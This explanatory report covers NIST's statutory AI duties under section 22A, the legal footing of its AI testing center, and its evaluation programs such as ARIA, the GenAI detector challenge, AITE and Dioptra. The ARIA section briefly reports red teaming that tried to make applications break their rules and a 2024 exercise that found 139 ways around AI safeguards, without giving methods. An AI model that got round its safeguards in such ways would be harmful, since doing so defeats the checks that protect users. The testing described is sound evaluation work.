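# NIST's AI mandates in law and the legal footing of the US AI Safety Institute

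## What is NIST, and where does a federal office get its legal authority?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a scientific agency within the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the national standards of measurement and works with industry on technical standards, the shared specifications that let one company's product work with another's. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, Congress added a section on artificial intelligence (AI) to NIST's founding law. Nearly three years later, the Commerce Department opened an office inside NIST to test advanced AI models. No statute names that office, which works under laws that Congress wrote for NIST as a whole. How secure its legal basis is depends on what kind of agency NIST is and on general rules about where federal offices get their powers.

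The Commerce Department opened the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by October 12, 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### A laboratory that does not regulate

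Congress founded NIST on March 3, 1901, when it turned the Office of Standard Weights and Measures into the National Bureau of Standards. The agency took its present name in 1988. An "organic statute" is a law that creates an agency and sets out its duties and powers. NIST's is the NIST Act, now a chapter of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal laws. The President appoints NIST's Director, with the Senate's consent, and the Director answers to the Secretary of Commerce. Five laboratories do most of the technical work, on materials, physical measurement, engineering, information technology and communications. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, put NIST's funding at around $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

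Section 2 of the act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, establishes NIST as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and lists 13 functions and 32 activities. Many of the activities are typical of a measurement laboratory, such as calibrating instruments and selling reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories use to check their readings. Congress has added to the list over the years, and it now includes research on test methods for computer systems and work on voluntary guidance about cyber risks. The last item gives NIST wide power to undertake other activities the Director thinks appropriate, provided they are "similar to those specified".

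Section 2 does not allow NIST to license products, fine companies, or make them submit products for testing. This is what NIST means when it calls itself "a non-regulatory agency". Congress did not use that phrase in the act's statement of purposes or list of functions, so the description rests mostly on NIST's lack of regulatory powers. Congress went further on cyber risk by stating that the Director "shall not prescribe" particular solutions. It also barred federal, state and local agencies from using information that companies share with NIST for that work to regulate those companies.

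The description has some small exceptions. The Commerce Department's order *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016) delegates the Secretary's powers to the Director, including authority over the safety marking of toy and imitation firearms, which is subject to binding federal rules. But most of what NIST publishes for industry is not binding by itself. NIST typically contributes to voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards that a standards body agrees on in an open process and that companies may ignore. Such a standard becomes compulsory only if someone else requires it, such as when a regulator writes it into a rule or a customer writes it into a contract.

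### How an office comes to exist

Congress can create an office by naming it in a statute. It created NIST that way, and one unit inside NIST, the Fire Research Center, has its own section of the NIST Act. The executive branch cannot abolish an office that Congress has established. In 1973 a federal court in Washington stopped the Nixon administration from dismantling the Office of Economic Opportunity, because Congress had set up that agency by law and required its grant programs to run until June 1975.

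Many offices have no such statute, according to *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. A department head creates them by combining two general powers. The first, from the "housekeeping statute" (5 U.S.C. § 301), is the power to make regulations for governing the department and for the "distribution and performance of its business". The second is the power to delegate to subordinates tasks that Congress gave to the department head.

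This combination of powers has held up fairly well under review. In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare set up an Office of Human Development Services and put existing programs under it. The Comptroller General, who heads the audit agency of Congress, concluded that the two powers together were enough. The Secretary of Labor later created an Administrative Review Board and let it issue the department's final decisions on whistleblowers' appeals. No statute had created the board, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2005, relying on the housekeeping statute and on a 1950 reorganization plan that allowed the Labor Secretary to delegate. (The Secretary of Commerce cites a reorganization plan of the same year in delegating to NIST.) The board's decisions had legal force, so an office without its own statute can exercise real power if that power first belonged to the department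 head. However, the Congressional Research Service lists one military appeals decision, from 2014, as pointing the other way.

If Congress has specified who may use a power, officials cannot delegate it to anyone else. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *United States v. Giordano*, where the statute let the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General whom the Attorney General chose, approve wiretap applications. The Attorney General had let an executive assistant approve them, so the prosecution could not use the evidence. Delegation is less restricted at NIST. The Secretary of Commerce has delegated to the Director the functions that the NIST Act gives the Secretary, and the 2016 order allows the Director to redelegate them to "any employee of NIST". A new unit inside NIST can therefore receive any of those powers without a new law, but it cannot receive a power that neither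 the Secretary nor the Director has.

A NIST office that no statute establishes can be abolished without a vote in Congress, as happened to the Center for Nanoscale Science and Technology, which had no section in the NIST Act. In February 2020 the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads NIST signed the Commerce Department's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), an order on the agency's internal structure. The order abolished the center and moved its functions to the Physical Measurement Laboratory. The work continued because the order told the laboratory to keep running the nanoscale facility for outside researchers, and NIST still had its statutory task of doing research on nanotechnology.

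### What an executive order can add

Sometimes a President prompts the creation of a new office. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave NIST a set of tasks on AI, and NIST launched the AI Safety Institute to help carry them out, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The legal authority to act on the order still had to come from powers the Commerce Department already held.

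No statute gives the President a general power to issue executive orders, and the Constitution does not mention them. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, lawyers accept the practice as an inherent part of the President's office, but the legal effect of any one order depends mainly on the authority behind it. A House committee gave the standard account in 1957, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* still uses it: orders that rest on the Constitution or on a statute "may have the force and effect of law".

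Without authority from a statute or the Constitution, an executive order is only an instruction to staff. The President can tell agency heads which lawful things to do first and how to use the discretion Congress has left them, but cannot expand what they may lawfully do. The Supreme Court wrote in 2022 that federal agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided". If a President ordered NIST to license AI models before their release, the Director would have no licensing power under section 2 of the NIST Act to delegate, and a company that released its model without a license would break no law. The President also cannot fund an agency's work by executive order, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress.

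The Constitution gives the President a few powers that do not require authorization from Congress, such as recognizing foreign states, but it would be hard to argue that testing commercial software is one of them.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI. By the next day NIST had retitled its AI page, first published in 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017). A State Department cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Officials could rename the center because no statute had fixed its name, but the section that Congress added to the NIST Act keeps its heading, "Standards for artificial intelligence", until Congress amends it.

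### Authorization, money and organization

Arguments about whether Congress has "authorized" the center tend to run four things together.

| Term | Who makes it | What it does | Example from NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing statute | Congress | Creates an office or program, or gives an agency power to act | The NIST Act, including its AI section, 22A |
| Authorization of appropriations | Congress | States how much Congress may later provide, and provides no money itself | $93.7 million for AI work in fiscal year 2025 |
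| Appropriation | Congress, normally every year | Provides money that the agency can spend | $750.8 million for NIST in fiscal year 2012 |
| Internal organization | The department head, or an official with delegated power | Arranges staff and tasks into units | The 2020 order that abolished the nanotechnology center |

Any of the four can be present while another is missing. In section 22A, for example, Congress authorized appropriations of $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million for 2025, and no sum after that. The section's duties have no end date, so they remain in force, and Congress can keep funding the work without authorizing new sums, as it often does for other programs. Congress may also authorize a sum and then appropriate less, or nothing, which can leave the agency with a duty it lacks the money to perform.

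A critic who says Congress never authorized the center might therefore mean that no statute names it, that NIST lacks the power to do the center's work, or only that Congress has set no sum of money for it. The second charge is much more serious than the first, because a department head can create an office that no statute names but cannot give NIST a power it lacks.

An appropriation has some legal weight of its own. If Congress funds a specific entity for a specific function, the executive branch generally may not move that money to a different entity without new legislation. This ties the money to an office while the appropriation lasts, but it does not define the office's duties or keep the office open after the money runs out.

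Internal organization leaves the fewest public records. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's public list of organization orders still showed the February 2020 order as the one governing NIST's structure. That order predates the center and includes no AI office. This omission does not make the center unlawful, since a Secretary can assign work in other ways.

### "Shall" and "may"

In a statute, "shall" imposes a duty and "may" grants a power. Under section 22A, as it appears in the U.S. Code, NIST "shall" support the development of technical standards for trustworthy AI, while its Director "may" establish testbeds, which are controlled settings for finding out how a system fails.

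The difference between a duty and a power matters when an administration would rather not act. Courts have ordered agencies to perform duties they were neglecting. In a 2013 case, *In re Aiken County*, a federal appeals court held that the President must follow a statutory mandate so long as Congress has provided money for it and the President has no constitutional objection. Officials don't risk such an order when they leave a power unused. They can lawfully use it heavily under one President and not at all under the next.

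The verb after "shall" matters nearly as much. A duty to publish a document by a given date is easy to check, but a court would have little basis for deciding whether NIST had met a duty to "support the development" of standards. NIST could meet that duty with a large research program or, arguably, by sending a handful of staff to committee meetings. Section 22A gives its duties and powers to "the Institute" or "the Director," not to any unit inside NIST, and the Director can choose which unit does the work.

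"Shall" also appears in the Commerce Department's internal orders, where it is weaker. Under the 2020 order, the Physical Measurement Laboratory "shall" develop the national standards of length, mass and time, and NIST staff have to follow that until an official signs a new order. According to the center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center "will" make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Commerce officials can rewrite that list at any time, but the legal power to do any item on it must come from something Congress has said NIST may or shall do.

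## What did Congress tell NIST to do about AI in 2020?

Congress gave NIST a few AI duties and authorized its Director to do a longer list of other things. NIST must support AI standards and help develop them. It must also produce three documents that companies don't have to follow: a framework for managing AI risks, guidance on sharing data, and best practices for documenting data sets. Most research on measuring and testing AI systems is optional, even though measurement is NIST's main work.

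### How the provisions became law

Much of the text comes from H.R. 6216, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced in March 2020 with Frank Lucas, its senior Republican. The bill opens with a list of findings, two of which concern testing. They state that the federal government lacked a clear understanding of what AI could do, and that there were too few standards and benchmarks for judging AI systems before and after deployment.

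Kendra Horn, a Democrat from Oklahoma, added a version of the bill to the annual defense policy bill in committee, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative* (2020). The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent, and at first it was unclear whether the AI provisions would survive negotiations between the chambers, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). They survived, and Congress enacted the defense bill on New Year's Day 2021 by overriding President Trump's veto. The final NIST provisions also drew on two Senate bills, S. 1558 and S. 3891, as noted in Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021).

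NIST was already doing some AI work. A February 2019 executive order had required it to write a plan for federal engagement in AI technical standards, according to *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, NIST's list of its AI assignments.

The House bill would have been a freestanding law, but Congress put the main NIST provisions in the NIST Act, as section 22A. Congress also changed "shall" to "may" for a list of work on measurement, data and standards, so the law permits the Director to do that work but does not require it.

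### The section at a glance

Section 22A has eight subsections. The table covers the seven that assign work or grant powers and omits (h), which only authorizes funding.

| Provision | Duty or power | Deadline | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mission | Duty | None | None named |
| (b)(1) Measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards | Power | None | None named |
| (b)(2) Data sets for AI research and use | Power | None | Data sets |
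| (b)(3) Support for AI research institutes | Power | None | None named |
| (b)(4) Work on voluntary consensus standards | Power | None | None named |
| (b)(5) Contracts and other agreements | Power | None | Signed agreements |
| (c) Risk management framework | Duty | January 1, 2023 | A voluntary framework, periodically updated |
| (d) Participation in standards development | Duty | None | None named |
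| (e) Data sharing | Duty | January 1, 2022 | Guidance on voluntary data-sharing arrangements |
| (f) Data set documentation | Duty | January 1, 2022 | Best practices, including standards for describing data sets |
| (g) Testbeds (added in August 2022) | Power | None | Testbeds |

Each of the three deadlines is for a document. Congress attached no penalty to missing one, and section 22A does not require progress reports. But the next section of the NIST Act requires the Director to keep the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee "fully and currently informed" of everything NIST does.

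### What counts as AI

The 2020 Act defines artificial intelligence outside Section 22A, in a provision now at 15 U.S.C. 9401. The Code defines AI as "a machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives set by humans. Such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

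This definition covers spam filters as well as the most advanced chatbots, because it sets no threshold for a system's size, cost or abilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted the same definition but added a narrower category for the riskiest models, the "dual-use foundation model". Among other things, such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Section 22A has no such category. NIST can concentrate on advanced models or on ordinary ones, and Congress gave it little guidance on how to divide its effort.

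Congress used the word "trustworthy" in most of the subsections without defining it, and left the definition partly to NIST. Under subsection (c), the risk framework must set common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress listed 12 of these aspects, including safety, security, fairness, transparency and interpretability. NIST therefore helps define a term that affects the scope of several of its own powers.

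The recent change in terminology has not affected these mandates. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* still uses the term "artificial intelligence" and defines it the same way. That definition is based on what a system does, so the name NIST uses for a system does not affect whether section 22A covers it.

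### Supporting standards and taking part in them

Subsection (a) gives NIST a four-part mission. NIST must "advance" collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It must also "support the development of" a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI systems, technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI, and standards and guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias.

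Bias is the only subject of testing that Congress singled out in the mission. NIST must support standards for bias tests, but it does not have to run those tests on anyone's product. NIST's own list of mandates, updated in March 2026, still included the bias item.

Subsection (d) is more direct and provides that NIST "shall participate" in developing standards and specifications for AI. Congress intended this participation to ensure that the standards promote trustworthy systems, reflect the state of the technology, and are developed through transparent processes "open to all stakeholders". NIST cannot guarantee any of that, because it is one participant among many in the bodies that write standards. But a Director who withdrew NIST from AI standards work altogether would be breaking the law.

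Under (b)(4), one of the optional activities, the Director may also "support and strategically engage in" voluntary consensus standards, including international ones. Together, the two provisions set a minimum level of involvement and leave the strategy to the Director, who may have NIST lead committees, fund research that informs a standard, or push for a particular international text.

### The optional work on measurement

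Subsection (b)(1) allows the Director to support measurement research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. It lists nine suggested subjects. Some are technical, such as chips designed for AI and methods for cleaning and labeling data. Others concern record-keeping, such as documentation of a model's performance, training and testing.

Items (D) and (E) are closest to the center's work. Item (D) covers safety and robustness, including "control" and a system's ability to withstand adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make it fail. Item (E) covers auditing mechanisms and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for qualities such as accuracy and "safety assurance".

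The Director "may" support the work, and the work "may include" the nine items, so a Director could lawfully leave out all of them. The House bill listed seven items under a "shall". Congress added the two on documentation and made the whole list optional, but it also gave NIST the mission in subsection (a), which has no counterpart in the House bill's NIST section. As a result, NIST's mandatory duties are broad and loosely worded, while most of the specific tasks are optional.

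The last item, (I), is the widest. It allows work on "all other areas deemed by the Director to be critical" to developing and deploying trustworthy AI. Congress set no procedure for that judgment and did not require the Director to consult anyone or publish reasons. The Director can add subjects to the list but not kinds of activity, so work on any added subject must still be measurement research, best practices or voluntary standards. The Director could decide that a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is a critical area and support research on measuring it, but could not use (I) to order a company to take part.

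Congress made one area of AI measurement compulsory in a separate law, enacted nine days before section 22A. Under that law (15 U.S.C. 9203), the Director "shall support research" on the measurements and standards needed to build tools for examining synthetic content. The law was aimed mainly at generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to produce convincing fakes by competing against another that tries to detect them. But it also covers "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content", which is broad enough to include today's image and video generators.

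### Data, partners and contracts

The remaining powers in (b) cover research resources and ways of working with outsiders. Under (b)(2), the Director may produce data sets for AI research, development and use. These are to be curated, standardized, representative, secure and "privacy protected", among other qualities. This resembles NIST's long-standing work on reference materials.

Subsection (b)(3) lets the Director support "one or more institutes", which are outside organizations that win grants in competitions. It does not provide for an office of federal employees inside NIST, such as the AI Safety Institute. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, each institute must be a partnership of public and private organizations and must support research across multiple universities and other bodies. An institute can spend its grant on testbeds that let users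 evaluate AI systems before deployment, so some of its work may resemble the AI Safety Institute's. NIST helped set up one of these institutes, TRAILS, with several universities, according to *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

Subsection (b)(5) lets the Director enter into contracts, grants, cooperative agreements, "cooperative research and development arrangements" and "other transactions", on terms the Director considers appropriate. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party share research work. "Other transactions" are agreements outside the standard forms of contract and grant, so agencies can negotiate their terms more freely. An AI company that lets NIST study an unreleased model might want custom terms on secrecy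 and liability, and this power lets NIST offer them.

The provision requires the agreements to further the purposes of "this division", which is a drafting slip because the NIST Act has no divisions. The House bill used "this Act", and the phrase presumably changed when Congress made the bill part of a larger law that does have divisions. The editors of the U.S. Code think "this division" "probably means" the part of the 2021 defense law that contains the whole National AI Initiative Act. On that reading, NIST can use the power for anything that serves the purposes of the AI Act, not just those of section 22A. The slip has mattered less since 2022, when Congress added almost identical contracting language to NIST's general powers.

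### The three documents

Subsection (c) required what became the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST had to work with public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The framework had to identify standards, practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also had to include case studies, align with international standards "as appropriate", and avoid requiring any specific technology product. The House bill would also have barred NIST from prescribing "specific solutions", as the law on NIST's cyber risk work still does, but Congress left that out of the final text. The duty is slightly soft, because the Director only has to "work to develop" the framework. NIST issued the first version in January 2023, the month it was due, and must update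 it "periodically", with no interval stated.

The law uses firmer verbs and sets earlier deadlines for the two data documents. Under (e), the Director "shall" develop guidance to help industry, federal agencies and federally funded research centers set up voluntary data-sharing arrangements. The guidance must include options for partnerships that give each side a reason to share the data it has collected. The part of the U.S. Code that covers the National Science Foundation's AI programs requires the foundation to give its grantees data-sharing guidance that is "consistent with the standards and guidelines" developed under (e).

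Subsection (f) requires the Director to develop best practices for data sets used to train AI systems. These must include standards for metadata, the information describing a data set, that cover where the data came from, why the data set was created, what uses its owners have authorized, and which populations it includes or leaves out. The practices must also include privacy and security standards for data sets "with human characteristics". The House bill made this part of the data-sharing guidance, with a shorter list of properties, but Congress made it a separate duty with its own deadline.

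For a reader in 2026, (f) may be the most interesting of the three. Congress asked for standards on recording the origins and authorized use of data nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, and publishers and artists now argue with AI companies about both. Congress did not require any developer to apply the standards.

### What Congress added in 2022

Congress returned to the subject in the CHIPS and Science Act, signed on August 9, 2022. Section 10232 of the text as later amended, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-167* (2023), contains two AI changes.

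The first inserted subsection (g) into section 22A. It allows the Director to establish testbeds, including virtual ones, to support "robust and trustworthy" AI. The testbeds can be used to examine the weaknesses and conditions that lead a system to fail or malfunction, or that leave it open to attack. The Director is to coordinate with the private sector and universities, and with other federal agencies where appropriate. On its list of mandates, NIST describes the 2022 Act as directing it to establish testbeds, which overstates the provision because the Director may choose not to establish them.

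Congress put the other AI provision outside the NIST Act, at 42 U.S.C. 18937, and this one is a duty. According to the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence*, the Director "shall" keep up NIST's support for work on AI and data science. The Director must also carry out the activities of the 2020 Act, including through:

- expanding NIST's capabilities, including scientific staff and research infrastructure;
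- supporting measurement research for advanced AI chips and hardware;
- supporting technical standards and guidelines that promote safe and trustworthy AI;
- creating a framework for managing AI risks;
- developing and publishing cybersecurity tools, encryption methods and best practices for AI and data science.

It is not obvious how the 2022 law's order to carry out the activities of the 2020 Act fits with section 22A. The better reading is that only the five listed items are compulsory. Treating every option in the 2020 Act as an obligation seems too strong, because the same section of the 2022 law gives the Director a choice about testbeds, which would be odd if Congress wanted to remove all the other choices. Even the narrower reading changes something, because research on measuring AI chips was optional under (b)(1) and now appears in a list that follows "shall". The first item is the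 nearest Congress came in either law to telling NIST to build up its AI staff, though it does not specify by how much or where in the agency they should work.

Several other provisions of the 2022 Act apply to all of NIST's work, including its work on AI. Congress gave NIST the general contracting power and required the Commerce Secretary to report every year to four congressional committees on any "other transactions" made under it. The reports must explain why NIST needed that form of agreement and what oversight it put in place. Section 22A does not require such reports. Until August 2027, the Act also allows up to 15 appointments of scientific and technical experts outside the normal federal hiring and pay rules. It directs the head of NIST to lead the exchange of information among federal agencies on international technical standards.

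### The authorized sums

Congress authorized appropriations in subsection (h) of $64 million for fiscal year 2021, $70.4 million for 2022, $77.44 million for 2023, $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025. The amounts grow by 10 percent a year and total about $391 million.

The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), which has section 22A as first enacted, lists the same five funding amounts as the House bill of March 2020. Congress did not change them when it made most of the specific work optional and added testbeds. The amounts cover the section as a whole, with nothing set aside for the three documents or for measurement.

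In the 2020 Act, Congress authorized $868 million for the National Science Foundation's AI research and education in fiscal year 2021, more than 13 times what it authorized for NIST that year.

### No office and no power to compel

Companies can choose whether to work with NIST under section 22A. The word "voluntary" appears six times in the section, describing standards, the risk framework and data-sharing arrangements. No subsection lets NIST demand information from a company, require it to submit a model for testing, or penalize it for ignoring a standard. But a company that signs an agreement under (b)(5) is bound by what it promised in it.

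The section also creates no office, and Congress did not tell NIST to set up an AI unit or put anyone in charge of the work.

Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress provided for new bodies by name, including a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office in the White House and an advisory committee on AI. It also provided for an AI center in the Commerce Department, but at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, with $10 million authorized for fiscal year 2021.

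## What has NIST done on AI measurement and evaluation under the 2020 provisions?

NIST's laboratories have run several AI evaluation programs since section 22A became law, but most have been pilots. One studied how chatbots behave when people use them, with applications from five organizations. Another, on telling AI-written text from human writing, drew teams from 14 organizations. The newest program, which tests models on data their developers have never seen, opened in July 2026 with results for a single model. Subsections (b) and (g) make all of this work optional. The Information Technology Laboratory runs these programs separately from the center's tests of advanced models.

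### How to measure an AI system

NIST can check a kilogram weight against a national standard, but no such standard exists for an AI model's reliability or safety. Researchers therefore have to choose a property, build a test for it, check that the test measures that property, and state how uncertain the result is.

A genomics test that NIST (2026) specified in May shows the steps on a small scale. The property measured is a model's ability to check a list of genetic variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. In each of 10,000 trials, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants and must answer whether every variant on the list is correct. Experts confirmed the reference answers. The score is the average of the rate at which the model approves lists that contain a mistake and the rate at which it rejects correct lists.

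NIST estimates the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping, or recalculating the score on many random resamples of the trials. In NIST's *AITE Test Results*, an unnamed example model has an average error rate of 0.561, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.549 to 0.572. This is slightly worse than the 0.5 a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from which trials happened to be in the test. It does not measure validity, which here means whether a good score would carry over to a geneticist's daily work. Validity is usually the hardest part of measuring AI.

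### ARIA and realistic use

NIST announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in June 2024, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*. NIST aimed to observe what happens when people use an AI application, which a fixed set of test questions cannot show. Mark Przybocki, head of the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number" is often not enough to describe such complex systems.

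Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested them in three ways:

- Model testing used scripted prompts to check basic abilities.
- In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules.
- In field testing, people used an application for everyday purposes and then filled in a questionnaire.

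The tasks were everyday stand-ins for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect users' dietary needs, which stood in for risks of personalization such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it gave travel advice, which tested whether models confidently stated false information.

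Seven annotators made 1,582 judgments on 508 dialogues, according to the full pilot report from NIST (2025). NIST combined judgments like these with the testers' questionnaires into a risk score called the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. An application's overall score is its highest score from the three kinds of test.

| Scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
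|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Meal Planner has the worst overall score, but field testers were fairly content with it. Its 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted test, a set of eight prompts about cooking hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible explanations in *Branching Out*. Users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the model may handle automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals. In the last case, the test would be invalid for its purpose. The pilot was too small to settle the question. Its three examples drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

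The table does not rank the applications because each one did a different task and NIST had not yet worked out how to calculate the uncertainty of the scores. The human judgments were also uncertain. Annotators who reached the question of whether an application had broken one of its rules could not tell in 111 of 741 cases (15 percent).

The index was to have ten dimensions, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, but the pilot measured only one, validity and reliability. NIST has since listed a planning manual for organizations that want to run similar evaluations.

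Another part of ARIA produced findings that NIST did not release. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The reported reason for withholding the findings is political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant also says that the report never came out and hints at politics, but the post's only evidence is the timing, January 2025, when the administration changed. Section 22A did not require NIST to publish the findings.

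### AI-written text and its detectors

NIST's generative AI program, whose pilot began in April 2024, tests systems that produce content against systems that try to detect it. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) report in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* that "generator" teams had to summarize sets of 25 news and other source documents, and "discriminator" teams had to decide whether a person or a machine had written each summary.

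Entities from 13 countries submitted 172 registrations, but only 14 organizations took part, with six generator teams and 11 discriminator teams. NIST added summaries from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a baseline. The test sets grew over three rounds from 104 summaries to 530 and then 1,683, including 180 written by people.

Iyer and colleagues scored the detectors in two ways. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector gives a random AI summary a higher "AI" score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector with an AUC of 1 can still be useless if, for example, all its scores are close to zero. The Brier score reveals this problem because it measures the average squared gap between the detector's probability and the truth, which is 1 for AI text and 0 for human text.

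In the pilot, some generators could fool most detectors, and some detectors could identify the output of almost every generator. Iyer and colleagues found that detectors improved from round to round, but this may partly reflect weaker teams leaving, since the number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to eight and then six. The pilot also left out text that people and AI write together, which is probably a large share of what teachers and editors now see.

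NIST's later text challenge widens the program by adding a "prompter" role and testing whether false or misleading narratives are believable, as well as whether they pass for human writing.

*2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Seo, Iyer and Lee, sets out these roles. Another challenge in 2025 measured the quality of code that AI systems write to test other software. NIST scheduled a new text challenge and one on image watermarks for October 2026.

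### Tests that developers have not seen

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is the latest of the Information Technology Laboratory's evaluations. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two ways for outsiders to take part. Data providers contribute a data set that nobody else can get, along with a task for it. Model providers submit a model, and NIST runs it on the tasks and publishes the scores under the provider's name.

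NIST keeps the test data secret to prevent contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it from the internet, and a published test can easily end up in the training data. A model trained on the questions and answers may score well from memory, which makes its score a poor measure of how it would handle a new problem. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known test without making it better at anything else. Secrecy lets NIST use some valuable data that the owners could not release publicly. However, outsiders cannot inspect the questions or check the labels, so they have to trust NIST's work.

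AITE opened with three tests, in genomics, quantum science and public safety, all for models that take both images and text. In each of the quantum test's 641 trials, the model receives an image of a measurement from a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons, and gives the probability that the image shows one dot, two dots or none.

In the public safety test, the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether an emergency is taking place. There are 3,000 trials, and the videos are scripted. The specification from NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that real events occur 1 percent of the time. The score therefore works out as:

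miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

With that weighting, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to a model's score. The example model scored 0.069, so it must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the events. A fire department that worried more about missed emergencies than wasted time would want different weights and might prefer a different model.

Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on model safety, but these three tests measure how accurately a model does a job. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* against assuming that results on so few tasks will hold for new ones.

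### Dioptra and the outside institutes

Dioptra is free software that lets users attack a machine-learning model under controlled conditions and measure how far its performance falls. NIST released version 1.0 in July 2024. Dioptra has no participants or rankings because it is a tool for others to run their own evaluations. It is probably the closest match among NIST's programs to the testbeds in subsection (g).

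Under (b)(3), NIST supports TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, together with the National Science Foundation. The University of Maryland leads the institute, which began in 2023 and studies how to involve the public in the design of AI systems.

NIST also has Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure. In August 2026, it announced that it would carry out two projects through them for the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI (NIST, 2026). It is unclear whether these centers count as institutes under (b)(3), which Congress wrote for partnerships that win competitive grants.

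### What NIST cites as its authority

NIST rarely presents this work as a response to section 22A. In June 2021, five months after the section became law, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) introduced the agency's AI measurement work as "part of its mission". The AITE overview and road map do not mention any statute, and neither does the introduction to the generative AI pilot report.

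NIST cited a specific assignment for ARIA, but it came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which called for guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still published the ARIA pilot report that November, as its powers under the NIST Act did not depend on the order.

Section 22A(b)(1) clearly covers benchmarks and tests of robustness, whether or not NIST's reports cite it. But section 2 of the NIST Act already allowed research on test methods for computer systems, so NIST could probably have run all these evaluations without the 2020 provisions. The generative AI program has a firmer legal basis, because the separate law on synthetic content requires such research.

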